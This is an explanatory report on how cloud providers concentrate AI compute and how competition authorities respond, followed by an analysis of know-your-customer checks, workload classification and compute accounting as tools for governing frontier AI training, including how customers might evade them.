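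A cloud provider can rent compute to everyone and still keep its largest clusters for itself and its partners, so the supply of cloud compute and the ability to build frontier models can be concentrated to different degrees. AWS, for example, caps self-service reservations at 2,048 H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which supplies Anthropic, had the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025, more than 240 times that cap.

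### Who sells cloud compute and who owns the chips

Amazon, Microsoft and Google receive most of what businesses spend on cloud infrastructure. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts their combined share at 63% in the third quarter of 2025, up from 61% two years earlier. In the next quarter, Amazon had 28%, Microsoft 21% and Google 14% of a $119 billion market, according to Synergy's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* gives a combined share of 67% for the second quarter of 2026. That figure also comes from Synergy but may cover a narrower range of services, so it is weak evidence of a sudden rise.

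Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares in per cent. For the three largest providers, the late-2025 shares give:

28² + 21² + 14² = 1,421

If no other provider has more than 5%, the rest of the market adds at most about 180. US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, so the global cloud market is only moderately concentrated on this measure. Some regional markets are more concentrated. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* gives European shares of 30% for AWS and 25% for Microsoft Azure, whose squares add up to 1,525 before counting other providers. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) estimated each company's share of infrastructure spending in 2024 at 30–40%, so the two alone contribute at least 1,800.

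These shares cover websites, storage and databases as well as AI, so chip ownership is a more direct measure of who controls AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Meta owned roughly a tenth of the total but has no cloud business, so the other four, which rent out chips, owned about 60%.

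Google's share alone was about 25%, equivalent to five million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rent abroad.

Epoch AI converts different chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. This ignores differences in memory, networking and software, so two companies with the same total may not be able to train the same model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also counts chips by owner rather than user, so when OpenAI trains a model on Microsoft's chips, they count as Microsoft's.

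### Who uses the chips to build frontier models

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025. The table adds the main owners of the hardware.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% confidence interval | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
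| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceXAI |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were running and the developers used 51%.

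Much of the world's AI compute runs things other than the leading developers' models, such as recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and open-weight models. But the leading developers' share is growing. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Epoch AI presents this as a naive calculation, since nobody knows whether either growth rate will last, but it shows how quickly the share left for others could shrink.

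None of the five developers reached this scale as an ordinary cloud customer. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory have parent companies that own huge numbers of chips, and SpaceXAI built its own data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power, but hyperscalers are among the largest investors in both.

### Why large providers have an advantage

Data centres have high fixed costs, which favour companies that can spread them over many customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that hyperscalers will spend $770 billion on capital projects in 2026. They spent $156 billion in the first quarter, about 100 times CoreWeave's quarterly revenue at the end of 2025.

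A large customer base also makes it easier to keep chips busy. If two providers pay the same for a chip, but one rents it out 80% of the time and the other 60%, the second has to charge a third more per hour to recover the cost. A large provider can also use idle chips for its own products.

Scale also helps hyperscalers design their own chips. A $1 billion design adds $1,000 to the cost of each chip if the company makes a million, but $100,000 if it makes 10,000. Google's own chips, called TPUs, provide almost four million of its five million H100-equivalents, so it depends much less on Nvidia than other cloud companies do.

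Marciniak describes a cumulative advantage in which compute leads to better models, better models attract customers, and customers' payments finance the next generation of infrastructure. A company that starts with less compute then has to catch up with a competitor that is still growing.

#### Scarce chips

When chips are scarce, suppliers choose whom to serve first. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia disclosed that four or five customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. Cloud companies then choose among their own customers. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* cites a US Federal Trade Commission finding that hyperscalers prioritised large companies they had invested in over smaller start-ups when allocating scarce chips.

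Cloud companies also prefer large customers because a contract for several years lets them borrow to build a data centre, while a start-up's one-month contract for 64 GPUs does not. Large customers can therefore crowd out small ones even when the provider has no wish to harm the smaller customers. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of the tight supply and the rise of about 30% in GPU rents in early 2026.

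#### Credits and committed spending

Cloud companies often give start-ups free credits, which help those with little money. A start-up with $100,000 in credits could rent about 19,000 H100-hours at AWS's reserved price, almost enough to train one of the models in *Alignment Pretraining*. But the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator points out that credits can also tie a start-up to one provider, just as they can a research group.

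Cloud providers give larger customers discounts for promising to spend a certain amount. A customer that has promised AWS $10 million must pay the full amount whether or not it uses the service. Until the customer has used up that commitment, a rival would have to offer compute almost free to win any of the work. The effect on the whole market is less clear, since providers also compete to offer the best discount before the customer signs. The CMA examined these agreements in its cloud inquiry and did not conclude that they harmed competition.

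#### Switching costs

Cloud companies usually let customers move data in for free but have often charged "egress fees" to move it out. At an illustrative nine cents a gigabyte, moving out a 100-terabyte dataset would cost $9,000. Moving out the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, which take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, would cost about $13. Egress fees are therefore a small obstacle for a customer that only wants to take a trained model elsewhere, and a larger one for a business that stores a lot of data or moves it between clouds every day.

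Rewriting software usually costs more. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on cloud services and a rival provider offers the same services for 10% less. If rewriting its software to switch takes $300,000 of engineers' time, the company needs three years to recover the cost, and the rival's prices may have changed by then.

Switching providers is easier for AI training than for many other cloud uses. A customer that rents bare nodes and uses common open-source software can move to another provider when its reservation ends, as long as the new provider has similar chips. Moving from Nvidia's GPUs to Google's TPUs is harder because the customer may have to adapt and retest its code. An application that relies on one provider's databases, security tools and hosted models is even harder to move.

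#### Control from chips to applications

Ramzanali's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* describes how Google designs chips, runs a cloud, develops Gemini models and owns the search engine and phone software through which people use them. Microsoft and Amazon also operate at all these levels. This vertical integration creates a conflict of interest. A start-up that sells an AI coding tool may rent its compute from Microsoft, which owns the coding platform GitHub. Microsoft then sets the price of compute for a company that competes with one of its own products.

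Integration also has benefits, since Google can design its chips around its own models and customers get services that work together. Marciniak accepts that integration can lower costs but warns that several competing models may all depend on the same cloud or chip supplier. A customer who switches models may then be no less exposed to an outage or a price rise.

There is little evidence that integrated companies refuse to serve rival developers altogether. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes business customers' use of Gemini and outside customers' own work. It also supplies Anthropic, one of DeepMind's main competitors. But outsiders cannot see how Google allocates chips when it does not have enough for both its own AI work and outside customers.

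### How an investment returns as cloud revenue

When a cloud company invests in an AI developer, the developer often promises to spend money on that company's cloud. Suppose a provider invests $10 billion and the developer agrees to buy $8 billion of compute from it. If the compute costs the provider $4.8 billion to supply, the provider has in effect paid $6.8 billion for its stake:

10 − 8 + 4.8 = 6.8

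The provider also reports $8 billion of revenue, and other clouds cannot compete for that business. An outside investor would have to pay the full $10 billion for the same stake.

Under the partnership terms that Microsoft and OpenAI published in October 2025, for example, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft kept rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032 but gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute, which had let it take on new contracts before other cloud providers could.

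Microsoft had committed about $13 billion in funding to OpenAI by then, so the new purchases were worth about 19 times its investment. Most of the money would have to come from OpenAI's customers and other investors. The purchases also equal five years of compute spending at the $50 billion OpenAI planned for 2026. They give Microsoft large, predictable demand but expose it to heavy losses if OpenAI cannot pay.

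The partners also share revenue when a cloud company sells the developer's models to its own customers, so the cloud company gains when those sales grow. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, before 2026 OpenAI recorded 20% of the revenue from such sales as its own and did not pay for the compute. Anthropic records all the revenue, then pays for the compute and gives the cloud company a share. If a customer spent $100 on each developer's models through a cloud company, OpenAI would have reported $20 and Anthropic $100, so comparing their reported revenue can be misleading.

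Exclusive terms have weakened over time. The October 2025 agreement still made Azure the only cloud for API products that OpenAI developed with others. By May 2026, Amazon's Bedrock service was also offering OpenAI models. OpenAI had become important enough to demand better terms, which a new developer could not easily do.

### Has renting lowered the barriers?

OpenAI and Anthropic are the best evidence that renting from the cloud has spread power over AI. OpenAI increased its computing power about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025 while owning very little hardware. At the Indian server prices that Mint reported, buying enough H100s to match the computing power it had at the end of 2025 would have cost between $61 billion and $96 billion. The real cost would have been lower, because newer chips offer more performance for the money. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on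 cloud compute in 2025.

Renting spares a developer a large upfront purchase, but one that needs $16 billion a year still faces a very high barrier. The companies most willing to help it pay are often the cloud providers that will receive the money. Renting more clearly benefits a company that trains small models or adapts open-weight ones, because it can start with a single node and stop paying if its product fails.

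Large developers also reduce their dependence on any one supplier by renting from several. Anthropic added CoreWeave in April 2026 to its existing suppliers, Amazon and Google, and OpenAI signed deals with Google in 2025 and Amazon in 2026. Anthropic then agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2 from xAI. The price was up to $15 billion a year. Even if all the money paid for Colossus 1, the rent would be:

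15 × 10⁹ ÷ (300,000 × 8,760) ≈ $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour

This rate is above Nebius's on-demand price of $4.50, even though a customer of this size would normally expect a discount. Part of the payment covers Colossus 2, so the true rate is lower. The deal shows that a developer may rent its chips to a direct competitor if the price is high enough. It also made an entire AI supercomputer unavailable to other customers.

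#### Are neoclouds real competitors?

Neoclouds add sellers to the market, and some are growing fast. Synergy reports that CoreWeave grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue within two years and entered the top ten cloud providers. Synergy's list of fast-growing smaller providers also includes Crusoe, Nebius and OpenAI.

CoreWeave's revenue was still about 1.3% of the cloud market at the end of 2025. FastForward's *Microsoft, Google chip away at Amazon's cloud dominance as neoclouds rise* quotes the view that smaller providers cannot reduce the three leaders' shares in the short term, however fast they grow. Channel Dive reports that the market was growing at 28% a year in late 2025. If the market kept growing at that rate and CoreWeave doubled its revenue every year, it would take more than five years to reach Google's current 14% share.

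This comparison understates neoclouds' importance for AI because the market includes many other services. Still, neoclouds owned at most 21% of AI compute, since the five hyperscalers owned 71%, Chinese companies about 5% and xAI about 3%. The remaining 21% also included compute owned by others, including governments, universities and other businesses.

Neoclouds also depend on one supplier and a few customers. CoreWeave buys its GPUs from Nvidia, which is also one of its investors. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's 2025 share prospectus. That share may have fallen since CoreWeave signed large contracts with OpenAI and Meta, but those companies are also among the world's biggest users of compute.

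When Microsoft resells neocloud capacity, the supply of compute increases, but the customer still buys from Microsoft on its terms. A neocloud puts more competitive pressure on hyperscalers when it sells directly to many customers.

Nvidia has a reason to support neoclouds, because they buy its chips and do not design rival ones. Selling to them makes the cloud market more competitive than selling only to hyperscalers would. But a neocloud that loses its supply of new GPUs cannot switch to its own chips, as Google can.

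### What competition authorities have found and done

In January 2025, the FTC published a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested in the developers in return for shares, rights to revenue and, in some cases, influence over decisions or exclusive rights. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' clouds.

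FTC staff identified three main risks. The partnerships could limit other companies' access to compute and engineers, make it harder for the developers to change providers, and give cloud companies confidential information that competitors lack. As a study, the report could not change the companies' contracts, and it did not find that the companies had broken the law. The partnerships have since changed considerably, so its description of particular terms is partly out of date.

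In July 2025, the CMA concluded that competition in the wider cloud market was not working well (DCD, *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*). Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year, which the inquiry blamed on technical barriers and egress fees. It also found that Microsoft's licensing terms put rival clouds at a disadvantage. The inquiry group recommended that the CMA investigate whether AWS and Microsoft have "strategic market status", which would allow it to impose rules on them.

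The CMA has not opened that investigation for cloud services. In March 2026 it said it would instead monitor voluntary steps by both companies. In October it reported that the companies had removed transfer fees for customers who leave, reduced them for customers who use several clouds, and begun to connect their data centres with Google's. It says barriers remain, for instance in how customers manage staff access across clouds, and plans another update in spring 2027.

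The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip* reports that Microsoft welcomed what it called the CMA's acknowledgement that Microsoft's cloud position did not justify formal regulation. Microsoft's description goes further than the CMA did, since the regulator is keeping a full cloud investigation under review. The CMA has also proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, which could lead to rules on using Microsoft licences with other clouds. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

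The European Commission has gone further towards binding rules. In June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that AWS and Azure should be "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law for companies that control important routes between businesses and their customers. Neither service met the law's numerical thresholds. But The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition* reports that the Commission pointed to their scale, investment and switching costs, and called their AI tools and partnerships a "decisive factor" when customers choose a cloud.

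The Commission had not announced a final decision by 30 November 2026. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* cites two unnamed sources who said the Commission would designate both services within weeks. The companies would then have six months to comply with duties that include limiting how much they favour their own products and letting customers move data and connect other services. Maruccia, in *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers*, puts the maximum fine at 10% of global annual turnover.

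Amazon argues that more regulation would make Europe less competitive. Microsoft objects that the Commission overlooked the growth of Google Cloud and Gemini. Microsoft's point has some merit for AI, since Google owns more AI compute than anyone else. But the Commission is assessing Europe's whole cloud market, where AWS and Azure are the two largest providers. The Commission is separately investigating whether the DMA's duties, which lawmakers wrote mainly for consumer platforms, suit cloud services.

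Another EU law, the Data Act, already covers switching between cloud providers of any size. Since September 2025, providers have had to let customers leave with no more than two months' notice and normally complete the move within 30 days. They can take up to seven months if a faster move is technically impossible. Until 12 January 2027, they may charge customers what the switch costs them. After that, switching must be free, including data transfers. Providers can still charge at cost for regular data transfers between two clouds, and they can impose penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early.

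The penalties matter most for AI customers, who increasingly sign contracts for three years or more to secure GPUs. The Data Act can make it free to move their data, but they still owe the remaining rent. The British and European measures focus on switching and on unfair treatment by software owners. None of them addresses who gets scarce chips, which was one of the FTC's main concerns.

### Possible remedies

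Ramzanali proposes several rules for the US cloud market, including data portability, non-discrimination duties and separation of the cloud businesses from their parent companies. Each rule addresses a different source of power, and they could work separately or together.

Portability and interoperability rules would require free data transfers and common technical standards. They are the least disruptive option, and Europe has already adopted some of them. But common standards can slow innovation if providers have to wait for agreement before changing a service. Providers may also recover the cost of free transfers by raising prices for everyone. And customers gain little from the right to leave if no other provider has capacity available.

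A non-discrimination rule would require providers to serve all customers on reasonable terms and treat them equally. This addresses favouritism more directly, but equal treatment is hard to define when chips are scarce. Suppose a provider has 10,000 GPUs available, but one AI company wants 9,000 and 200 universities want 20 each, for a total of 13,000. Cutting every request by the same proportion would give the company about 6,900 and each university about 15. An auction would also apply the same rule to everyone, but it would probably give the company all 9,000 and leave 1,000 for the universities to share.

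Ramzanali would also prohibit committed-spend discounts that harm competition. Some of these discounts reflect real savings, because a provider can finance and plan a data centre more cheaply when it knows it will have customers. A complete ban could therefore raise prices for some customers. The rule would also have to let providers refuse dangerous customers without letting them use safety as an excuse to refuse competitors. Publishing the reasons for refusals, which Ramzanali suggests, would make abuse easier to detect.

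Separation would require Amazon, Microsoft and Google to sell their cloud businesses. The new cloud companies could not offer their own AI models or applications, so they would have less reason to favour one developer over another. Ramzanali compares this to past laws that stopped railways from owning coal mines. He also argues that shareholders might benefit, because investors could value the cloud businesses separately.

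Splitting the companies would not create more sellers of compute. AWS would still have 28% of the market and could still sign an exclusive contract with a developer. Separation could also make AI more expensive if it broke up useful cooperation, such as the joint design of Google's chips and models. Separation would take years and probably lead to long court cases, since AWS provides 66% of Amazon's profits. The case for it is stronger if conflicts of interest are too subtle for a regulator to police through non-discrimination rules.

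Governments could also build their own compute, and Marciniak argues for public research capacity alongside competition policy. Unlike the other remedies, public compute could give priority to users whom the market serves badly. But public projects are small compared with the largest private ones. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used nearly 1,300 times as many H100-equivalents as the NAIRR's H100-class GPUs provide. Even one of the EU's planned gigafactories, with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, would have only about 6% of the compute OpenAI used then. Taxpayers would also bear the loss if the chips became outdated or stood idle. A public cluster could be worth that cost as a source of independent research, but to limit what the hyperscalers can charge, it would have to be many times larger than any currently planned.

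## What can a cloud provider know about its customers, and what can it stop?

A cloud provider owns the machines its customers use, so it can measure how much compute each customer takes and cut off their access. It usually doesn't know what they use the compute for. A provider is therefore well placed to notice a customer training a frontier model, but would struggle to notice one fine-tuning a small model to write fraudulent emails.

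### Four roles for providers

Heim and colleagues argue that governments should use compute providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. They describe four roles for providers. As securers, providers protect customers' models and data from theft. As record keepers, they store information on who used which hardware. As verifiers, they check what customers say about themselves and their work, and as enforcers, they limit or end customers' access.

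Two papers from 2026 give newer ratings for some of these tasks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) uses a four-point scale: deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no fundamental research), requiring research and development, and speculative. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates checks that could help enforce US export controls. "Medium" effectiveness in that paper means that a sophisticated actor could still evade the check.

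| Role | Task | Heim and colleagues, 2024 | Ratings from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and data | Feasible against opportunists, not against well-resourced experts | None |
| Record keeper | Store billing and usage data | Highly feasible | Ansari: deployable now |
| Verifier | Check identity | Likely feasible with a rigorous process | Ansari: near-term. Avellar and Grunewald: medium (for chip exporters) |
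| Verifier | Recognise the type of job | Likely feasible for large-scale training and inference | Ansari: deployable now with cooperative customers, near-term with evasive ones |
| Verifier | Count the compute used | Feasible | Avellar and Grunewald: medium, not yet in use for export controls |
| Verifier | Check code, data or model | Not possible without seeing them | Ansari: requires research and development |
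| Enforcer | Suspend an account | Highly feasible | Ansari: deployable now |
| Enforcer | Block one particular model | Not possible without seeing code or data | None |

All these ratings are the researchers' own judgements. Ansari also relies on Heim and colleagues for much of the evidence about cloud providers, so the agreement between the two papers is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Cloud providers already do much of the security work. They guard the buildings, update the hardware's built-in software, keep customers' machines separate and run firewalls. Customers are responsible for their own passwords, staff permissions and software. The thieves who stole cloud accounts in 2026 mostly logged in with valid customer credentials, so better security at the data centre would not have stopped them.

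### What providers check now

Heim and colleagues drew on the privacy policies of six providers, including AWS, Google Cloud and CoreWeave. Providers typically collect names, email addresses, phone numbers, payment details and tax numbers, and sometimes government identity documents. They also record the device and internet address a customer logs in from. They use this information to send bills, sell other services and detect fraud, but a customer can fake much of it.

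Quotas are a second control, because a customer who wants more hardware has to ask for it. But they seem designed mainly to ration hardware and prevent unpaid bills, not to establish who the customer is. In the Google Cloud break-in that ITmedia described, the intruder applied for a larger GPU quota from the stolen account.

A limit on the number of chips also doesn't limit the total compute a customer can use over time. A customer who kept renewing AWS's largest self-service reservation (2,048 H100s) would use 10²⁵ FLOP in about 20 weeks, at a cost of about $36 million. The EU presumes systemic risk at that level of compute.

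Customers who negotiate a contract get more attention. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggests that providers may already do something similar to an identity check on these customers, to make sure they get paid. But a credit check only shows whether a customer can pay, so a front company funded by a government would pass easily.

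Cloud providers can suspend customers who break their terms of service, and Heim and colleagues describe such suspensions as common. They suggest that providers could add rules on safe AI development to these terms without waiting for a law. To enforce such rules, a provider would still have to detect violations.

### How a know-your-customer scheme would work

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious ones. Egan and Heim propose a similar scheme for companies that rent out large amounts of AI compute.

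The scheme starts with a threshold, measured as the total FLOP a customer uses. Egan and Heim suggested setting it at the amount used to train leading models of 2023 such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. The government would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it if algorithms improve or raise it if defences against misuse improve.

A customer that expected to cross the threshold would first have to give the provider proof of incorporation, an address, a tax number and the names of its directors and senior managers. The provider would also identify the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it, and record their nationality, home address and identity number. It would check these details against government registers, and ask what the compute was for and whether the customer would sublet any of it.

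Most customers this large order their chips well in advance, so the provider could finish these checks before the job began. For customers whose use grew gradually, the provider would track their total use and set warnings, for example at 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold without completing the checks, the provider would end the customer's access.

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and a customer runs 1,024 rented H100s at 40% utilisation. It uses about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP a day. The warnings come after 143 and 229 days, and the customer crosses the threshold after 286. With ten times as many chips, the warnings come after 14 and 23 days and the cut-off after 29. The provider would then have about two weeks between the first warning and the cut-off to trace the customer's owners, which may not be enough if they are hiding behind several foreign companies.

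The provider would look more closely at customers with warning signs, such as appearing on a US sanctions or export-control list, strong ties to a country of concern, unclear sources of money, or a request for far more compute than leading models need. It would report these cases to the government, which could order it to pause or end the service. The provider would also keep records of the customers it had supplied and refused, so that investigators could check its decisions later.

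Providers have a commercial reason not to ask awkward questions of customers who spend millions of dollars. Egan and Heim point out that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties for more than a decade, until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Reporting then rose sharply. A know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for compute would probably also need penalties large enough to matter to providers.

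Even a well-enforced scheme would not catch misuse that needs little compute. Egan and Heim accept that some specialised models below the compute threshold already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, but they think lowering the threshold to catch them would collect too much information to be useful and burden the industry.

Extending the scheme from training to inference would be difficult for another reason. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari notes that KYC for training usually concerns a few identifiable customers who commit to long jobs. A service that runs finished models receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other software, and has much less time to consider each one.

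### What the provider can see

Providers collect different information at each level of the system. The table summarises what Heim and colleagues found.

| Level | What the provider can see | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Name, payment details, internet address, login times | Often |
| Billing | Type of chip, number of chips, hours rented | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between nodes | Yes, but the job will probably run less efficiently |
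| Node | How busy the chips and their memory are | Yes, but the job will probably run less efficiently |
| Job | Normally none of the code, data or model | Does not apply |

Every provider has billing data. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers in 2023 and 2024 and found that they often also collected cluster and node data to make their services run better. How much detail a provider can see depends on what the customer rents. With a virtual machine, the provider runs its own software underneath the customer's and can take measurements from there. With a "bare metal" node, the customer controls all the software, so the provider may have to rely on power use and network traffic.

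Providers can't see customers' code and data partly because they promise not to look unless the customer agrees, the law compels them or they need to keep the cluster working. They also monitor their own employees' access. Customers with valuable models would be unlikely to accept weaker protection. As a result, the provider doesn't normally know which model a customer is running, what data it was trained on, or whether someone has removed its safeguards.

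### Recognising the type of job

Providers can use these measurements to infer whether a customer is training a model, running one or doing something else. This is called workload classification. The simplest method uses only the details of the customer's order. For example, a customer who rents 20,000 GPUs on a fast network for three months is probably training a large model.

More precise methods look for signs of training. During training, the chips stay about equally busy for weeks, the nodes exchange data in regular patterns, and little traffic enters or leaves the cluster. A cluster used for inference constantly exchanges data with users, and its workload tends to rise and fall with demand.

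Software can learn to recognise these patterns. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers, trained on data from more than 3,000 GPU jobs on an MIT cluster, that distinguished AI workloads across ten types of model with 95% accuracy. Classifiers using only power data have reached similar accuracy on other kinds of large computing job.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work in a commercial cloud. The researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves, with standard software and few hardware configurations. According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested classifiers on customers who are trying to evade them.

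Even a classifier with 95% accuracy would be too inaccurate for a provider to use on every job. Suppose the provider runs 10,000 jobs a year, 20 of which are training runs it must report, and the classifier mislabels 5% of each kind. It would correctly flag 19 of the training runs but also flag 499 other jobs, so 96% of the flagged jobs would be false alarms. If the provider first excluded every job with too few chips for a frontier run, and this left 40 jobs including all 20 training runs, the classifier would still flag the same 19 but only one other job.

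Heim and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the few hardware configurations that can train a frontier model efficiently. Providers would test their classifiers on known jobs on that hardware and ask customers who rent it to declare what they are doing. They would compare the declarations with their measurements and investigate any mismatch. They would have to repeat the tests as training methods changed, because new methods can produce different patterns.

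A customer could disguise a training run by using unusual number formats, sending extra traffic out of the cluster or leaving chips partly idle, but this would waste compute. If the disguise cut utilisation from 40% to 30%, a $1.6 billion frontier run would cost about $530 million more, while a $40 fine-tuning run would cost only about $13 more. The extra cost is therefore a real deterrent only for very large jobs.

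For smaller jobs, even a classifier that always identified the type of job correctly would not help a provider much in detecting misuse, because harmful and harmless jobs can be of the same type. For example, fine-tuning a model to answer customers' questions can use the same hardware in the same way as fine-tuning one to deceive them.

### Counting the compute

Compute accounting estimates how many FLOP a customer has used. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula:

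compute = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

For 1,024 H100s running for 30 days at 40% utilisation, this gives:

989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 2,592,000 × 1,024 ≈ 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Renting these chips from Nebius on demand would cost about $3.3 million. Their total computation would be about a tenth of the EU's threshold and 1/480 of Epoch AI's estimate for the frontier run.

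The provider knows from its bills the type of chip, the number of chips and the hours used. Utilisation is the least certain input. If it were 30% instead of 40%, the total would be 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and at 50% it would be 1.3 × 10²⁴. A provider that knows nothing about utilisation can assume 100% and get an upper limit of 2.6 × 10²⁴. That limit also depends on the number format, because an H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

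Hardware measurements can narrow this range. The H100 has counters that record how many operations it performs, but Ansari warns that Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. Providers can also estimate utilisation from memory traffic or, more roughly, from power use, which doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

The formula can also be used to check published figures. Heim and colleagues write that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to use 10²⁶ FLOP. By the formula, that many chips would provide 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so about 38,000 would be enough. A regulator that looked only for clusters of 60,000 chips would miss some customers who could cross the 10²⁶ threshold.

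A customer's total compute also includes experiments and failed runs. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run. The customer with 1,024 H100s may therefore have used only 2.6 × 10²³ to 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP for the final training run. A provider would need to classify each job to know which model it contributed to.

This method is accurate enough to find large training runs but not small harmful jobs. An error of one percentage point in utilisation would change the example total by 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest fine-tuning attack.

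### False identities, resellers and divided work

Customers can get round these checks by lying about who they are. Heim and colleagues report that by early 2024 some websites claimed to use AI to make convincing images of fake identity documents. Customers can also avoid forgery by using a shell company, which has genuine papers but hides its real owner.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest using automated services that search company filings for links to restricted organisations, although these services can only find links in their data. They also suggest comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business. Unusually high compute use by a biology laboratory, for example, might prompt questions. They rate this check as low in effectiveness, because a front company can choose a business that would explain its orders.

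When Microsoft resells a neocloud's compute, the neocloud can measure what its chips are doing, but Microsoft deals with the final customer. Unless the two companies combine their records, neither may be able to connect a suspicious job with the person behind it. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate anyone to whom a customer sublets compute.

A customer can also divide its work among providers. Suppose it rents 4,000 H100s from one provider for 30 days, saves the partly trained model, and continues training on the same number of chips for 30 days each with a second and third provider. At 40% utilisation, it uses 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP with each provider, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ in total. If the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, each provider sees only 41% of that amount and doesn't issue the first warning.

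Splitting a training run between providers is technically easy, since only the saved model and the training data have to move. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers record the rate of compute use as well as the total. A cluster of 4,000 H100s would reach the threshold in 73 days, so each provider could check the customer's identity at the start. Large data transfers at the beginning and end of a rental might also indicate that the job had run elsewhere.

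Using several providers at once is harder, because the chips have to exchange results over slow connections, but it is becoming more practical. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

Heim and colleagues argue that a well-chosen threshold would discourage developers from splitting a training run across providers. If each new generation of models needs about ten times as much compute as the last, and the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer trying to evade it would need more than ten providers. The argument is convincing for frontier models, since few providers have clusters that large, but not for a model slightly above the threshold, as the example with three providers shows.

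#### Sharing information

Providers could detect work that a customer has split between them by sharing customer information, as banks do to detect fraud. But competitors who share this information risk breaking US antitrust law. Egan and Heim cite a helpful precedent: the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission stated that well-designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They recommend similar guidance for compute.

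Two providers could also use a technique called private set intersection to find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists. It would match a company that gave both providers the same tax number, but it would miss two shell companies with different numbers unless the providers had already identified their common owner.

#### Auditing providers

Avellar and Grunewald propose regular audits of the compute that providers supply. Twice a year, a provider would calculate each large customer's total FLOP and compare it with the chip-hours it had billed. It would send the results and its records to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, or to an independent auditor. BIS would first have to set up a system to accredit these auditors. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, so it could probably review only a sample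 of the reports itself.

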